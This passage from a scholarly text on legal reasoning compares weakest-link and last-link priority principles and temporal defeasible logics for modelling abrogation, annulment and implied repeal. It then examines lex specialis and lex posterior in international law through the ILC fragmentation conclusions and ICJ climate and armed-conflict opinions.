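Greedy's answer is hard to defend as an application of rank, because O'Reilly disobeys the highest officer when he could have obeyed both the Colonel and the Major. Optimization works best for a corporal who wants to disobey only the lowest-ranking officer, but it discards the Captain's order even though no superior has said that the heating should be off. Reduction keeps that order and applies rank only to the Colonel's and the Major's orders, which directly conflict about the window. The defeasible logic described earlier gives the same answer as Reduction, because no rule opposes turning on the heating and the Colonel's rule is superior to the Major's.

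Part of the disagreement is about when the Colonel's order applies. Its condition is that the heating is on, but the Captain's order establishes only that the heating should be on. If O'Reilly hasn't turned it on, we might say that the Colonel's order doesn't yet apply to him. Liao and colleagues use systems in which one obligation can trigger another, which suits a corporal who is planning what to do.

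### Last rule or weakest rule

We can also treat the puzzle as a conflict between two arguments, where the Captain's order has strength 1, the Major's 2 and the Colonel's 3. The argument for opening the window uses the Captain's order and then the Colonel's, while the argument for closing it uses only the Major's.

The **weakest-link** principle gives an argument the strength of its weakest rule. The argument for opening the window has strength 1, so it loses to the argument for closing it, which has strength 2. The **last-link** principle gives an argument the strength of its last rule, so the argument for opening the window has strength 3 and wins. Liao and colleagues prove that when every pair of norms has a ranking, weakest link gives the same results as Greedy, and last link gives the same results as Reduction.

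Pardo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation*, trace the disagreement to two readings of priority. Giving a rule higher priority can mean that we should apply it earlier, which favours closing the window, or that applying it is more desirable, which favours opening it. They add that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor favour last link for legal reasoning, while Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol choose weakest link for handling inconsistent information.

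This division makes sense because a legal rank isn't a degree of confidence. Suppose we infer that a man is Scottish from his birthplace, and that he likes whisky because he is Scottish. If being born in Scotland is poor evidence of being Scottish, it is also poor evidence of liking whisky, however many Scots like it. But if a council validly classifies a building as a school, a statute about schools applies to it with the full force of a statute.

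Last link can still give a lower source too much influence on the outcome. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, a professor snores in a library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, people who misbehave lose access, and professors have access. Suppose the rule about snoring is a librarian's notice, the rule that professors have access is a university regulation, and the rule about misbehaviour is a statute. Under last link, the statute defeats the regulation, so the professor loses access. That is right if the librarian has the power to decide what counts as misbehaviour. If she doesn't, she has used a low-ranking notice to turn the statute against the university's regulation. Before applying last link, a judge should therefore check that each source in the argument had the power to decide the point it is used for.

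A different problem with weakest link is that two arguments tie when they share their weakest rule. Suppose the notice classifies snoring as misbehaviour, the statute denies access to people who misbehave, and the regulation lets them stay. Both arguments rely on the notice, so both have strength 1. A variant called disjoint weakest link ignores the rules that the arguments share and compares only the others, so the statute prevails. It would also break the tie between {*s*, *b*} and {*m*, *b*} in the cycling example, since without the by-law only the statute and the ban are left to compare.

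### Striking down a norm and leaving it unapplied

One of Alchourrón and Makinson's two methods keeps a single consistent set of regulations and discards the others, much like striking down a norm. The other, delivery, resolves the contradiction without changing the code, much like leaving a norm unapplied, as courts must do with national rules that conflict with EU law.

In a finite code that contains a contradiction, we can resolve the conflict by ranking the regulations, or by choosing propositions to reject and keeping one of the largest sets of regulations that implies none of them. The two methods are provably equally powerful, since each can produce any result the other can. We therefore can't tell from the verdict in a single case whether a court has struck a norm down or left it unapplied. The difference appears only in later cases, which an unapplied norm may still govern.

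The choice also determines which judges can act. Before the *Simmenthal* judgment of 1978, Italian judges referred conflicts between statutes and Community law to the Constitutional Court. The Court of Justice held in *Simmenthal* that any national judge must disapply the conflicting statute without waiting for another body to remove it. Disapplication protects the litigant sooner, but the statute stays on the books, and officials and citizens may continue to follow it.

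The primacy of EU law does not fit well with Guastini's account of rank. He treats a court's power to disapply a norm as one sign that the norm is lower, and he considers a norm invalid if it contradicts a materially higher one. National statutes are lower than EU law by the disapplication test. Yet a national rule that conflicts with EU law continues to exist, as the Court of Justice held in the refund cases described earlier. The simplest solution is to drop the claim that contradicting a higher norm always makes the lower one invalid.

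## Lex posterior as change in the law over time

Suppose a city council permitted vehicles in the park in 1990 and banned them in 2005. In 2006 the city charges a driver who took her car into the park in 2004. A program that only ranks the ban above the permission would find her guilty, although vehicles were allowed on the day she drove. The ranking gives the right result for a car in the park today, but it omits the date when the ban began to prevail.

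*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes a system that gives every norm a time stamp and ranks conflicting norms by the order of their stamps. This may be enough for a machine deciding what to do next, but courts mostly decide cases about past events. In an example from *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2021), a city requires all taxis licensed since 2015 to be yellow, and a couple of years later it requires taxis licensed from 2018 to be black. A taxi licensed in 2016 must still be yellow, even though the black rule is newer. To get this right, a program has to treat the new rule as changing the law from a certain date.

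It can also be unclear which norm is later. Italy enacted its 2018 budget law on 23 December 2017, and the law came into force on 1 January 2018. One paragraph applied only from 2019, while some of the tax effects reached back to December 2017. A program that compares dates has to pick one of these. If lex posterior rests on the idea that the legislature's latest decision counts, the program should pick the date of enactment. Otherwise, if a government cancels a rule before it takes effect, the cancelled rule could count as the newer one.

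### How far back a change reaches

Whether lawmakers change the law expressly or by implication, a separate question is how far back the change reaches. Abrogation, as we saw, works only for the future, while annulment also removes past effects. The table adds retroactive enactment, which applies a new norm to earlier events:

| Change | Earlier facts, case closed | Earlier facts, case still open | Later facts |
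|---|---|---|---|
| Abrogation, express or implied | The result stands | The old norm applies | The old norm does not apply |
| Annulment | The result loses its legal basis | The old norm does not apply | The old norm does not apply |
| Retroactive enactment | The new norm may unsettle the result | The new norm applies, back to the date it sets | The new norm applies |

The first column shows only what follows from the change itself, because a legal system may still protect closed cases. The middle column is easy to get wrong. If a legislature abrogates a norm in 2012 and a court decides a case in 2013 about events in 2011, the court still applies the norm, because it was in force when the events happened.

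Tamargo and colleagues show how much can depend on whether a law is abrogated or annulled. An Italian act of July 2008 suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and three other office holders during their terms. Under the penal code, a crime lapses after a set period, which does not run during a suspension. Tamargo and colleagues imagine a prime minister accused of taking bribes at the start of 2006. If parliament abrogates the act at the start of 2011, the period ran only until July 2008, so two and a half years count. If the Constitutional Court annuls the act, the suspension never took effect in law, so all five years count and the prime minister is closer to escaping prosecution.

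Some changes fall between abrogation and annulment. *Changing Legal Systems*, by Governatori and Rotolo, gives an example in which a 2006 norm classifies people with an income below €5,000 as needy, and a second norm gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature abrogates the first norm retroactively, lowers the limit to €3,000 and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. Someone who earned €4,000 might keep the house, since she already had a right to it. But she shouldn't keep the status of a needy person, because she would then qualify for medical aid despite earning more than the new limit. Jurists say that an abrogation can block some past effects in this way, but that blocking all of them would make it an annulment.

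### Rules and conclusions with dates

Between 2005 and 2010, Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo, Giovanni Sartor, Monica Palmirani and Régis Riveret, working in Queensland and Bologna, extended defeasible logic to represent such changes. They published a first version in 2005, which Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, set out, and several variants followed. The main additions are these:

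- **Conclusions have dates.** A persistent conclusion holds until something interrupts it, like the duty to pay for the damage after a car crash. A transient one holds only at a given moment, like the duty not to speak loudly in church, which lasts only while you are there.
- **Rules have dates.** A program can use a rule only from the time it comes into force.
- **The legal system is a series of versions.** Each new law produces a new version, and each version has its own timeline of past and future.
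- **Some rules are about rules.** The conclusion of a meta-rule is itself a rule, so a meta-rule can create, alter or remove one.

Each version of the law has its own timeline, so a later version can treat the law at an earlier date differently. *Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics for Modelling Norm Modifications* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues) gives the example of a law of 2001 that a later decision nullified in 2005. The version current in 2007 no longer includes this law among those in force in 2001, but the version current in 2001 still does, because the decision didn't alter earlier versions.

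The superiority relation can change over time too. In January 2007, South East Queensland banned garden watering but let odd-numbered houses water on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. For these houses, the permission outranks the ban on a Tuesday, but the ban prevails on a Monday.

A program tests a conclusion much as in plain defeasible logic, but for a given time and under a given version of the law. The supporting rule must be in force in that version, and a persistent conclusion may have begun before the given time. The program must then counter every opposing rule that takes effect between the start of the conclusion and that time.

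The program must also prove that each rule it uses exists with that content. The rule may be there from the start or come from a meta-rule, but no undefeated meta-rule may have given it different content.

Suppose that under a rule in force from 1 January, people whose income for the previous year has exceeded $100,000 by 31 January pay a top rate of 50 percent. On 15 February the legislature lowers the rate to 30 percent. An employee passes the threshold on 4 January. The program derives a rate of 50 percent if she files her tax return on 20 January and 30 percent if she files after 15 February. Her income is the same in both cases, but the program applies the rule as it stands when she files.

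### A tax enacted in year 1 and removed in year 3

Suppose a country has two tax rules, both in force from the start of year 1:

- *r*₁: owns a boat in year *x* ⇒ owes €400 for year *x*, until paid
- *r*₂: has not paid the boat tax by the end of year *x* ⇒ owes a €40 penalty, until paid

Maria buys a boat in year 2. The tax office bills her €400 under *r*₁. She doesn't pay, so at the end of the year she also owes €40. At the start of year 3, the state removes *r*₁. The other rule stays in force, and Maria keeps her boat.

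If parliament **abrogates** *r*₁, the version for year 3 contains a meta-rule that makes *r*₁ void from year 3. A void rule still exists but has no conclusions. In this version's timeline, *r*₁ was still in force in year 2, so the program derives that Maria owed €400. The duty and the penalty both persist because nothing has interrupted them. She owes no tax for year 3, so her total is €440.

If a court **annuls** *r*₁, the meta-rule makes *r*₁ empty from year 1, so legally the rule never existed and Maria should owe nothing. The program may not reach this result if it carries conclusions forward from one version to the next whenever the rule behind them still exists. It would drop the €400 tax because *r*₁ no longer exists, but keep the penalty for not paying it, because *r*₂ still exists and its condition held when the program applied it in year 2.

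| Seen from | Tax for year 2 | Penalty | Tax for year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3, after abrogation | €400 | €40 | none | €440 |
| Year 3, after annulment, blocking only *r*₁'s own conclusion | none | €40 | none | €40 |
| Year 3, after annulment, blocking everything that depends on *r*₁ | none | none | none | €0 |

A simpler program would carry no conclusions forward and recalculate everything from the current version. This gives the right result for Maria both after abrogation, because *r*₁ still applies to year 2, and after annulment, because the condition of *r*₂ fails. But it gives the wrong result for the person who earned €4,000. Her right to council housing should survive although the norm behind it no longer applies even to the past, and a program can represent this only if it carries some conclusions forward.

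Governatori and Rotolo solve the penalty problem by having the program mark conclusions as annulled. It marks Maria's tax debt, then the conclusions of every rule that depended on the debt, here the penalty. It then adds a defeater to block each marked conclusion.

Marking a penalty as annulled must not cancel it when another rule still imposes it. Suppose a third rule imposes the same penalty for filing an income tax return late, and Maria did that too. She should still owe €40. The program therefore adds a rule that the penalty isn't annulled if she filed late, and ranks it above the rule that marks the penalty as annulled. The penalty is then not marked, the defeater doesn't apply, and Maria owes the €40 for filing late.

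### Why not just delete the rule?

Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model changes in the law without dates. They started from belief revision, a theory of how to change a set of beliefs consistently. Alchourrón and Makinson, whose ordering of regulations we discussed earlier, developed it with Peter Gärdenfors in 1985, partly with legal codes in mind. In this theory, we remove a conclusion from a set while keeping as much of the rest as possible.

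This method gives strange results when applied to the conclusions of a legal code. Suppose a rule imposes the top tax rate on people with high incomes, and Nino has a high income. If we remove the conclusion that his income is high and rebuild the code from the remaining conclusions, we get a rule that everyone pays the top rate whatever they earn, so a change in the evidence about one taxpayer changes the tax law. The method also can't distinguish conclusions that depended only on the removed rule from those that had another basis.

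A second method leaves every rule in place and adds a defeater against the conclusion of the unwanted rule. With suitable rankings, the defeater blocks the conclusions it should, but the annulled norm is still in the code. Governatori and Rotolo thought this method suited exceptions better than removals.

Deleting the rule itself gives the right answer for annulment, because without *r*₁ nothing supports Maria's tax or her penalty. But it gives the same answer for abrogation, where she should owe €440. We could delete *r*₁ and then add her debts back as separate rules, but this fails when a change is retroactive. Suppose we retroactively add two rules to the original code, so that they count as having been in force from the start, and then remove one of them from that same starting point. The original code now has two versions, one from before the removal and one from after it, and a single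 sequence of codes can include only one of them.

They therefore gave each version its own timeline and treated annulment as stopping conclusions from passing into later versions. The argument against deletion isn't absolute, since Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, found that methods that revise the rules directly can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation. A program that never has to answer questions about retroactive changes could reasonably use the simpler method.

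### What the dates cost

Plain defeasible logic is fast, running in time proportional to the size of the theory. When dates are added, a program also has to prove that each rule it uses exists, as well as that the rule's conditions hold. Each question then needs two dates, one for the version of the law and one for the time within that version. Conclusions, rules and derivations may each persist within a version or across versions, and each choice gives a slightly different logic. A programmer has to choose the one that fits the legal system.

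Annulling a rule takes more computation than abrogating it. In an example with four rules, Governatori and Rotolo need one new rule to abrogate the first rule but eight to annul it. By their definition, one annulment adds at most two rules for each existing rule, plus three, so annulling a provision in a code of 1,000 rules could add about 2,000. A computer can easily store that many, but it is harder to follow every chain of conclusions that starts from the annulled rule, which Governatori and colleagues called a serious computational problem in 2007.

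Changes to the law can also conflict with each other. If a court annuls a provision and parliament rewrites it with effect from the same date, the program can't apply both changes. Meta-rules are defeasible, so the program needs an ordering among them, which a canon such as lex superior can provide.

### Implied repeal

In all these examples, an act names the rule it removes. Governatori and Rotolo recognise that a new norm can also change the law just by being incompatible with an old one. They study only explicit changes, which they find more interesting because there are many types.

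The dates resolve some implied repeals without any extra rule. Suppose a council closes a square to traffic from 1990, and a later decision opens it from 2005 without mentioning the first. Each decision has a persistent effect. To prove in 2006 that the square is closed, the program must counter the opposing conclusion that began in 2005, and it can't. To prove that the square is open, it looks for opposing conclusions that began in 2005 or later and finds none, so the later decision prevails without any ranking.

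This approach fails when both rules respond to the same event. The park permission and the park ban both apply when a car enters, so if a car enters in 2006, both conclusions begin in 2006 and the program produces no answer. It needs either a ranking or a general meta-rule, such as one that makes an earlier norm void from the date of a later conflicting norm.

Such a meta-rule is easy to write, but it can remove too much. If the 2005 ban covered only cars, making the whole permission void would also end the right to bring in a bicycle. The temporal logics handle this case better with derogation, which keeps the old rule and adds an exception. Someone still has to work out how far the two norms overlap and whether they conflict. American courts presume against implied repeal and prefer any reasonable reading that lets both statutes stand, so a judge may find no conflict between norms that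 a program treats as conflicting.

Tamargo and colleagues describe another approach, which gives each norm an interval of years and shortens it when a contradictory norm takes effect. If a norm runs from 2001 to 2008 and an incompatible one takes effect in 2006, the first norm's interval becomes 2001 to 2005. Nobody has to name the older norm, and its past effects are preserved. However, the approach doesn't record when each norm belonged to the legal system, so after the change the program can't show that someone planning ahead in 2003 could expect the norm to last until 2008.

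An implied repeal may also be recognised long after it happened. In July 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the legislature had impliedly repealed an 1849 law that opponents of abortion read as banning it. If the court was right, the repeal dates from the later legislation, but lawyers could reasonably disagree until the ruling. A model with versions can represent this by including the 1849 law in versions before July 2025 and treating it as void from an earlier date in later versions. Formally this looks like a retroactive change, although the court claimed only to recognise a repeal that had already taken place.

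De Martim (2026), who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that only a legally recognised event can change whether a norm is valid. He therefore proposes that legal search tools treat a norm as impliedly repealed only if an authority has recognised the repeal, and otherwise flag the question for a lawyer. This seems sensible because a tool that wrongly treated a norm as repealed would hide a valid law from users, although they will sometimes see two incompatible norms side by side.

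### Repealing a repeal

Now suppose that at the start of year 5 the state also removes the act that abrogated the boat tax. Maria still has her boat. Whether she has to pay depends on how the repealing act goes and on whether its effect outlasts it:

| The repealing act is | Tax for years 3 and 4 | Tax for year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| abrogated, and its effect persists | none | none |
| abrogated, and its effect ends with it | none | €400 |
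| annulled | €800 | €400 |

The first row follows the ordinary legal view that repealing a repeal doesn't restore the old law. It treats "*r*₁ is void" like Maria's tax debt, as a conclusion that still holds after the rule that produced it is gone. Governatori and Rotolo mark an abrogated rule's void status as persistent, which suggests this result, but the program must also keep that conclusion after the repealing act is gone. A legislature that wants the second result can say so in the new act.

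The third row follows from the meaning of annulment, because if there was never a valid repeal, the tax was in force throughout. The result is also harsh on Maria, who didn't pay in years 3 and 4 because the published law contained no such tax, yet *r*₂ now adds €80 in penalties. A legal system meant to protect people who rely on the law would need a further rule for cases like hers.

Changes to earlier changes complicate the record. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues note that a retroactive change makes the chain of versions fork, since we have to keep both the old history and the revised one. A court reviewing what a tax official did in year 4 needs the old history, in which there was no boat tax.

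Carpentier used revival to argue that the canons, including lex posterior, only determine which norm judges apply. On this view, the older 1990 permission would apply again if the council repealed the 2005 ban in 2015.

A programmer who agrees with him doesn't need to model implied repeal as removal. Once the ban has a starting date, a plain ranking gives the right answer for the driver of 2004, who entered the park before the ban was in force, and for a driver in 2006. It also restores the permission in 2015. For a country whose courts treat the older norm as permanently removed, the programmer would need a meta-rule that makes the permission void.

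## Lex specialis as a technique of interpretation in international law

One city council issued both the park permission of 1990 and the ban of 2005, so we could sensibly ask what it wanted. But different groups of states negotiate treaties for different purposes, so nobody could plausibly read all treaties as the work of one rational legislator. International lawyers still use lex specialis and lex posterior, though many give them more or less weight depending on the context.

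The fullest statement of this view comes from the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. In 2002 it set up a study group on the "fragmentation" of international law, meaning its division into specialised fields. Bruno Simma chaired the group until Martti Koskenniemi took over in 2003. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) sets out 42 short conclusions, and Koskenniemi (2006), in a study of the same title, gives the reasoning over about 250 pages. According to the blog post *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), the full Commission "took note of" the conclusions and commended them, so they are non-binding guidance for lawyers.

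### Many treaties and no legislature

The lawyer Wilfred Jenks wrote in 1953 that the world had no general legislature, so states made law through treaties in historical, functional and regional groups. He said these groups related to each other almost like separate national legal systems. The UN has since registered more than 50,000 treaties. Specialists in trade, human rights or the environment negotiate many of them, often knowing little about neighbouring fields.

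Disputes over the MOX plant, a nuclear facility at Sellafield in England, went before an arbitral tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a tribunal under a treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic, and the European Court of Justice. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which handled an early stage of the case, held that rights under these treaties exist separately even if their wording is identical. The context and purpose of each treaty can give the same words a different meaning.

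Two courts can also disagree about a single rule. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found that the United States wasn't responsible for everything the Nicaraguan rebels did merely because it had financed, trained and equipped them. Responsibility would have required "effective control". In 1999 the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided that "overall control" was enough. The canons can't resolve this disagreement because both courts were interpreting the same general rule. Within a country, a higher court could settle it, but no court has authority over these two.

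Presidents of the International Court of Justice warned about the fragmentation of international law. Koskenniemi and Leino's *Fragmentation of International Law?* argues that international law never had a clear hierarchy, and that the judges were worried less about coherence than about new tribunals promoting interests that traditional law had neglected. The International Law Commission originally called its topic the "risks" of fragmentation, then changed this to the "difficulties" that arise as international law expands.

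### Interpretation before conflict

The study group distinguished two relationships between norms that cover the same situation. In a relationship of interpretation, one norm helps to explain, apply, update or modify the other, and the judge applies both. In a relationship of conflict, the norms lead to incompatible decisions, so the judge has to choose between them. Under conclusion 4, judges should first try to read the norms as a single set of compatible obligations, an approach the group called harmonization.

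Australia and New Zealand relied on the 1982 law of the sea convention in a dispute with Japan over southern bluefin tuna. Japan replied that a 1993 treaty on this species was both more specific and later, so the older convention no longer applied. In 2000 the arbitral tribunal rejected this argument, holding that a treaty implementing a general convention doesn't necessarily end the convention's obligations. Japan still won on procedure, because the tribunal decided that the 1993 treaty excluded compulsory arbitration.

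On a strict definition, two norms conflict only if a state must break one to comply with the other. Koskenniemi prefers a broader definition, under which two norms conflict if they suggest different ways of dealing with a problem. For example, a trade treaty can frustrate the aims of an environmental treaty even if states can comply with both. He also rejects the idea that two treaties conflict only if they concern the same subject. A treaty on shipping chemicals is about trade, the sea and pollution, and people classify it according to their interests.

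The broader definition of conflict covers real problems that the strict one misses, but it also makes harmonization more important, since nearly any two treaties are in tension somewhere. Koskenniemi recognises that harmonization has limits, because although states can reconcile almost any treaties if they want to, a compromise may come at the expense of the weaker side. He thinks judges shouldn't treat a clear treaty right as negotiable.

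### Why the special norm usually prevails

Conclusion 5 gives priority to the more specific norm, whether the two norms are in one treaty, in two treaties or in customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states. Conclusion 7 justifies this priority on the grounds that special norms often suit the circumstances better, lead to a fairer result and better reflect what the parties intended. None of these reasons holds in every case, so they support a presumption that can fail. A special treaty can usually displace a general rule because most international law leaves states free to agree on something different between themselves.

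Under conclusion 9, the general rule remains valid, guides the interpretation of the special rule and applies fully to whatever the special rule doesn't cover. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that customary law continues to exist alongside a treaty even if their content is identical. Conclusion 15 applies the principle in conclusion 9 to whole fields of law. In 2000, for example, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held that customary law applies between WTO members except where the WTO treaties "contract out" of it.

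### Self-contained regimes

Some lawyers argue that a specialised field can be so complete that general law has little or no role in it. They call such a field a self-contained regime, but Koskenniemi found that they use the term for different things:

- **Special consequences for a breach.** Diplomatic law protects diplomats from arrest and also provides remedies if they abuse their position. In 1980, after Iranians had seized the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice called this a self-contained regime. A host state that suspects a diplomat of spying can expel him but can't retaliate by detaining him.
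- **Special rules on one subject.** After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles opened the Kiel Canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany, while other German waterways were open only to the victorious powers. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to interpret the canal rules by analogy with the rules for other waterways.
- **A whole field.** In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body considered the precautionary principle, which allows states to act before science has proved a danger. It held that, whatever the principle's status in environmental law, it had not become binding for the WTO.

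The study group accepted that such regimes can prevail over general law, but only under the same conditions as any other special norm. Koskenniemi also argues that no regime can be completely closed, because general law governs how states make, change and end special rules. This argument is convincing, but it establishes only that some general law always applies, not that the general law on retaliation applies to embassies.

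When a special regime is silent on a point, judges have to decide whether the silence is a gap, which general law fills, or a deliberate exclusion. The drowning problem also concerns how much a special rule displaces. Under Conclusion 16, general law applies again if a special regime fails, for example because states persistently ignore it. Without this rule, a state could agree to weak special remedies, disregard them, and then claim that they had replaced all the others.

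### What can block specificity

Conclusion 10 lists four considerations that may lead a judge to apply the general norm:

- The form or nature of the general norm, or the parties' intentions, may imply that it should prevail.
- The special norm might frustrate the purpose of the general one.
- The special norm might harm third parties who benefit from the general one.
- The special norm might upset the balance of rights and obligations in the general one.

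Suppose ten states agree on catch limits for a shared fish stock, and two of them then make a treaty doubling each other's quotas. Their treaty is more specific, but lex specialis should not protect it, because the higher quotas would defeat the purpose of the limits and leave fewer fish for the other eight states. Article 41 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties similarly restricts when some parties to a treaty can modify it among themselves.

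Peremptory norms (*jus cogens*) impose a stricter limit. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines them as norms that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions, and that only a later norm of the same kind can change. Commonly cited examples are the prohibitions of aggression, slavery, genocide and torture. If two states made a treaty permitting slavery in one port, it would be void despite its specificity.

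Peremptory norms are a kind of lex superior that rank higher because of their content and because states accept their superiority. International law doesn't rank treaties above custom or custom above treaties, so a judge can't identify the higher norm by its source.

Article 103 of the UN Charter sets a separate priority rule, under which members' Charter obligations, including those from binding Security Council decisions, prevail over their obligations under other agreements. According to the International Law Commission, a norm that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, whereas one that conflicts with Article 103 becomes inapplicable only to the extent of the conflict. If the Security Council imposes an arms embargo, a state must therefore stop deliveries under an existing arms treaty, but the treaty can apply again once the embargo ends.

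### Later treaties and different parties

Lex posterior works well when the same states make two treaties on the same subject, because they can change their earlier agreement by making a later one. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, the earlier treaty applies only to the extent that it is compatible with the later one.

Lex specialis does not resolve conflicts between treaties that have different parties. Suppose country A promises all the water from a reservoir to B, and later promises half of it to C. B never agreed to give up any water, and C also has a valid treaty. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, A owes each of them what it promised and is responsible for whichever promise it breaks. The International Law Commission's study group on fragmentation concluded that no general rule can determine which treaty a state in A's position should perform.

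Under conclusion 26, lex posterior is also weaker between treaties from different regimes. If the same states sign an environmental treaty in 1995 and a trade treaty in 2000, the later date creates no presumption that the trade treaty prevails. The states should instead try to accommodate both treaties without undermining the rights of other parties or of people whom the treaties protect. The weaker rule makes sense if lex posterior depends on states having changed their minds. The trade negotiators may never have considered the environmental treaty, so the later date is poor evidence that their governments had abandoned it.

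Some national legal systems settle whether specificity or date matters more, but under conclusion 6 a judge should decide this in context. The 1966 UN covenants on human rights were later and more general than the European Convention on Human Rights, but they didn't displace it. In *Slivenko v Latvia* (2002), however, the European Court of Human Rights refused to let Latvia use an earlier treaty with Russia on the withdrawal of Russian troops to limit the Convention. Latvia had ratified the Convention later, and the court reasoned that a state that ratifies it must bring its existing law into line with it.

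So the more specific instrument survived in one case and lost in the other. Judges' protection of individual rights could explain both outcomes, and this explanation fits the group's concern for the people whom treaties benefit. Neither specificity nor date alone would have predicted both.

### The right to life in war

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. Opponents relied partly on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary killing. The Court held that this prohibition continues to apply in war, but that "the applicable *lex specialis*", the law of armed conflict, then determines which killings are arbitrary.

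For example, a police officer who shoots a sleeping suspect ordinarily violates the right to life. A soldier who shoots a sleeping enemy soldier generally does not, because the law of armed conflict usually allows attacks on enemy soldiers even if they pose no immediate threat. The same right applies in both cases, but for the soldier, the law of armed conflict is the special law that determines whether a killing is "arbitrary".

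The Commission's group cited this passage to illustrate how general law remains in the background when special law applies. Some lawyers have read it more broadly, to mean that the law of armed conflict replaces human rights law in war. But the Court said that the Covenant continues to apply, which counts against that reading.

The Court changed its wording in 2004, in its advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. It said that some rights may fall only under the law of armed conflict, others only under human rights law, and others under both. It would therefore consider human rights law and, "as *lex specialis*", the law of armed conflict. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's military activities in the Congo, the Court repeated the three possibilities and again considered both bodies of law, but left out the words "lex specialis".

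The omission may mean that the Court no longer gives the law of armed conflict priority. It may also mean little, because the Court did not need to choose between the two bodies of law after finding that Uganda had violated both. The three-part classification doesn't specify which rights belong in which group, or what a judge should do if both bodies of law apply and conflict.

### Are the climate treaties special law?

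Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Other international law, including the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, may require more. High-emitting states therefore had a reason to argue that the climate treaties are lex specialis and displace these other duties.

In a May 2024 advisory opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea expressly rejected the argument that the Paris Agreement is lex specialis to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention obliges states to prevent pollution of the oceans, and the Tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions count as such pollution. It described the two treaties as separate and complementary, and held that complying with the Paris Agreement doesn't by itself satisfy the obligation under the convention.

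The International Court of Justice reached a similar result in July 2025, after states including the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Germany had argued that the climate treaties take priority. Just Security reports that the Court rejected the claim that states' climate obligations come only from the climate regime. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary by an environmental law organisation, notes that the Court also applied other treaties and customary law. According to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), the Court also rejected the claim for the consequences of breaking these obligations, so the climate treaties are not a self-contained regime in that sense either.

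The Court found no contradiction between the climate treaties and the other rules. The Commission had earlier proposed a similar test in its commentary on state responsibility, the law on what follows when a state breaks its obligations. Under that test, lex specialis applies only if two provisions on the same subject are actually inconsistent, or if there is a discernible intention that one should exclude the other.

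Whether the Paris Agreement conflicts with a stricter customary duty depends on whether it gives states a permission. If it only obliges them to set and pursue targets, a state can comply with both, just as a driver can obey two speed limits by keeping to the lower one. If it permits states to do no more than they promise, a duty to do more contradicts it. The emitters' argument depended on this second interpretation, which is difficult to defend because a treaty can let each state choose its target without making every choice lawful under all other rules.

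### Does a contextual canon predict anything?

The climate cases also show why critics distrust the canon. An oil tanker carries goods and can pollute the sea, so a shipping company can call trade law the special law while an environmental group says the same of environmental law. The International Law Commission acknowledges that "general international law" has no accepted definition. It defines general law as the counterpart of special law and adds that lawyers can usually tell the two apart from the context, which doesn't help when they disagree about which context matters.

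The lists of considerations leave judges similar freedom. If special law usually prevails unless it frustrates the general law's purpose, judges can often justify either result by stating that purpose more broadly or more narrowly. The canon then doesn't predict which result they will reach.

Michaels and Pauwelyn (2012), in *Conflict of Norms or Conflict of Laws?*, question the premise that international law is a single system. They observe that scholars often favour this view partly because it lets them apply lex specialis and lex posterior. The first conclusion of the International Law Commission's study group on fragmentation is that international law is a system, so critics can say that the group assumed what it needed in order to apply these canons. Jenks had already suggested an alternative in 1953, in which treaty regimes could be coordinated by rules like those that determine which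 country's law governs a contract between people in different countries.

Koskenniemi calls the canons guidelines that help lawyers relate norms to each other and justify a choice, and he doesn't claim that they give automatic answers. He thinks that legal reasoning creates much of the order that others expect to find already in the law. On this view, a state that invokes lex specialis has to explain what its norm is special in relation to and why that should matter in the case at hand. Its opponent can answer with the considerations in conclusion 10, and the judge has to give reasons for accepting one side's case.

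This is a good defence of the canon as a way to organise arguments, but it concedes most of the criticism about prediction. The canon still predicts some results. A detailed provision will normally prevail over a general one in the same treaty, no special treaty can legalise slavery, and after 2025 a state that can comply with both sets of rules will struggle to argue that one displaces the other. The canon predicts much less when two regimes with different purposes really conflict. We could test how much less by asking lawyers to forecast judgments from the parties' arguments, with and without the group's list of considerations. If the list didn't improve their forecasts, it would mainly be useful for writing judgments.

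### What a formal model could capture

Defeasible logic can express some of these conclusions easily. A general rule still applies wherever no special rule contradicts it, as in the example of the penguin's wings, and this matches conclusions 9 and 15. If the special regime is meant to be complete, someone has to add a rule that excludes the general law.

The logic can also express the difference between interpreting a norm and displacing it. We can write the approach of the 1996 opinion like this:

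- *r*₁: arbitrary killing ⇒ violation of the Covenant
- *r*₂: victim posed no immediate threat ⇒ arbitrary killing
- *r*₃: victim posed no immediate threat, victim was an enemy soldier in war ⇒ ¬arbitrary killing

If *r*₃ > *r*₂, killing a sleeping enemy soldier doesn't violate the Covenant. Killing a sleeping civilian does, because *r*₃ doesn't apply. If war displaced the Covenant altogether, *r*₁ would be void in wartime, and killing the civilian would violate only the law of armed conflict.

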